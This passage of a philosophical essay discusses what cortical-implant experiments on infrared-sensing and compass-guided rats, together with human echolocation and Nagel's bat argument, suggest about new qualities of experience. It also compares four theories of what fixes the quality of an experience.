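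Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, came closer to testing what the signal resembled. They put four detectors on each rat's head and sent the signal to the touch cortex in some rats and the visual cortex in others. All these rats had already learned the task with visible light. Rats with visual cortex implants took 1.3 days on average to reach 85 percent correct, compared with 3.8 days for the others. Six other rats that had never practised with visible light took about four days, whichever area received the signal.

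One explanation is that pulses in the visual cortex looked like a light, so rats that had learned to go to a light went to it. The researchers suggest instead that the earlier training had already directed the rats' attention to the visual cortex. They propose testing whether training rats on a touch task first speeds up learning with the touch cortex. But this test would not separate the two explanations, because a signal that felt like touch should also be easier to learn after a touch task.

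A commenter on Thomson's blog had suggested training a rat to find a particular pattern of infrared flashes, then showing it the same pattern in visible light with the detector off. If the rat immediately went to the light, that would be some evidence that the two signals seemed alike to it. Thomson objected that the rat would have an advantage because it already knew the chamber and how to get water. Comparing rats with implants in the two areas would remove this advantage, since both groups would know the chamber equally well. Even then, a rat could recognise the rhythm of the flashes without the signals otherwise feeling alike, just as a person can recognise a rhythm by ear or by touch.

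### Blind rats with a compass

In 2015 Hiroaki Norimoto and Yuji Ikegaya of the University of Tokyo stitched shut the eyes of 11 rats and connected a digital compass to each rat's visual cortex, according to Popular Science's *Brain-Implanted Compasses Let Blind Rats Navigate A Maze*. One electrode pulsed when the rat's head pointed north and another when it pointed south.

The rats had to find food that was always in the east arm of a T-shaped maze. The researchers sometimes rotated the maze so that always turning the same way would not work, and they spread the smell of the food over the walls. Discover reports that by the fifth day, the blind rats with a compass chose the right arm about 90 percent of the time, much like sighted rats. Blind rats without a compass did worse.

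Akst's *Sensing North* quotes Eagleman as saying the study demonstrates that the brain can take in "totally new senses". This is fair if a new sense just means a new source of information, but the rats' experience may have been ordinary. According to Labroots' *three blind mice brain implant aids navigation in blind rats*, Norimoto's own guess was that they saw white dots indicating which way their heads were pointing. If so, they would have been getting unfamiliar information through a familiar quality of experience.

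Science News' *Rats can navigate mazes, even when blind* describes two further results that show how little we can infer about the quality of the rats' experience from their success. Rats with the electrodes in the touch cortex did equally well. Pulses in the two areas might have felt as different as a flash and a tap, or they might have felt the same, and we can't tell which from the scores. Rats could also still find the food after the researchers turned the compass off, so by then they no longer needed to feel any signal.

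### The bat and the blind person's clicks

Neuronline's *Augmenting the Senses*, a summary of research on the infrared rats, mentions the prospect of knowing what it is like to echolocate as a bat does. The example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that people can imagine only with materials from their own experience. You can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down, but you are then imagining what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

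In a footnote, Nagel conceded that imagining a bat's experience might be easier than he supposed. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might "by extension imagine roughly" what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Nagel thought perceivers can differ by any degree, so such an understanding could be partial. This inference is more careful than the one from device users because it supports only a rough idea and relies on a human ability that resembles the bat's.

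Sighted people can echolocate too. In *human echolocation* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests closing your eyes and saying "shhhh" while you move a hand in front of your face. You can hear where the hand is. The psychologist Larry Rosenblum found that blindfolded students could tell apart walls at different distances, from about 1 to 3.7 metres, and most were surprised that they could. Presumably they had been using echoes for years without noticing anything that seemed like a separate sense. At this level of skill, echolocation seems to feel like ordinary hearing, if it feels like anything in particular.

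It is less clear what to expect at a bat's level of skill. Judging by students' experience, a bat's sonar might be like very detailed hearing, but Daniel Kish, who has far more practice, compares his echoes to vision. In *The Adjacent Case*, a personal essay about Kish, barnes7 suggests separating the spatial layout that an echolocator perceives from how it feels. Researchers can describe the layout and compare it with a sighted person's. This distinction is sensible, but a bat's sonar could have the same layout as Kish's and still feel different.

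Schwitzgebel notes that Nagel could have made the same argument with another unusual sense, such as magnetic orientation. The nearest human case would then be someone wearing a compass belt, which is a much worse comparison. Human echolocators hear with their ears, as bats do, but belt wearers have no organ that detects magnetic fields.

### What each theory predicts

Theories of what fixes the quality of an experience make different predictions about perceivers unlike humans. They also differ about the infrared rats:

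| What fixes the quality | Infrared rats with implants in touch cortex or visual cortex | A perceiver that shares no sense with humans |
|---|---|---|
| How the input changes with movement | The same quality in both groups, once trained | New, unless its input follows rules like those of a human sense |
| The brain tissue at work | Touch in one group, light in the other | Unknown, or no experience without living tissue |
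| What the experience represents | The same quality, if both groups represent infrared lamps | New, if it represents something that human experience doesn't |
| The quality's place among others | Depends on which sensations seem similar to the rats | New, if its pattern of similarities matches no human one |

The first row covers the sensorimotor theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates a broader version of it with a tomato. A being with different senses or ways of acting would interact with the tomato differently, so on this view its experience would have a different quality. The framework extends the point to robots, autonomous vehicles and swarms of tiny machines, whose bodies would shape any experience they had. But the theory can also predict familiar qualities. If a robot's camera input changed with its movements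 much as a person's visual input does, any experience it had should be rather like seeing. O'Regan and Erickson-Davis discuss building a robot that "feels" in an interview about the theory.

These predictions assume that learning a new set of sensorimotor rules brings a new quality. *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* tested this assumption with the belt, but its wearers mostly described better knowledge of familiar space. The infrared rats would provide a sharper test if they could describe their experience, because turning the head changes the signal in the same way whichever area of cortex receives it.

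Some theories that tie the quality of experience to brain tissue claim only that the type of cortex determines what an experience is like. If so, device users should have familiar qualities, but we could infer little from this about a creature with a very different brain. Others make the stronger claim that only living tissue can support experience. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) notes that the most restrictive views of this sort rule out experience in electronic computers. Device experiments can't test the stronger claim, because every user has a living brain.

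According to the third kind of theory, representationalism, an experience has its quality because of how it represents the world. Seeing red, for example, is representing a surface as having a certain property. On this view, a creature that perceived magnetic fields would have a quality of experience for them, and a belt wearer might have one for north. But a pocket compass also represents north, so a representationalist needs to explain when a wearer stops inferring north from the buzz and begins to perceive it.

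An example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, which Thomson quotes below his blog post, raises a harder problem. Churchland imagines people whose eyes respond only to far infrared, and who therefore see how hot things are. Ordinary people feel heat through the skin. If what an experience represents fixes its quality, seeing that a stove is hot and feeling that it is hot should have a quality in common, which is hard to believe. A representationalist could say that eyes and skin represent different things, such as the temperature of the stove and the warming of one's own body. That may be right, but then predicting a creature's experience requires knowing exactly what it represents, not just what it can detect.

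Nagel ended his article with an idea close to the fourth kind of theory. He proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to beings who can't have them. He thought that comparing red to the sound of a trumpet doesn't help much, but that people might be able to describe the structure of perception, though this would leave something out. Some philosophers hold that structure is enough to define a quality. On their view, red is the quality that is more like orange than like green, and so on for every other comparison. If they are right, people could in principle discover that a creature had new qualities, without sharing them, by finding out which things the creature experiences as similar.

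This works less well when there are few signals to compare. The belt's 16 positions form a ring in which each direction is most like its neighbours, and colours also form a ring. If only the pattern within a set of signals mattered, feeling north and east could be much like seeing two colours. A structuralist can reply that wearers also compare the belt's signals with other sensations, and that all 16 are far more like a tap on the waist than like any colour.

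If a perceiver shared no sense with humans, the two would have no taps or colours in common to use for comparison. People could only match the patterns within its senses to the patterns within their own, and a simple pattern would fit many human qualities equally well. A sense with just two signals, like the north and south signals in Norimoto and Ikegaya's implant, would fit almost any pair of human qualities.
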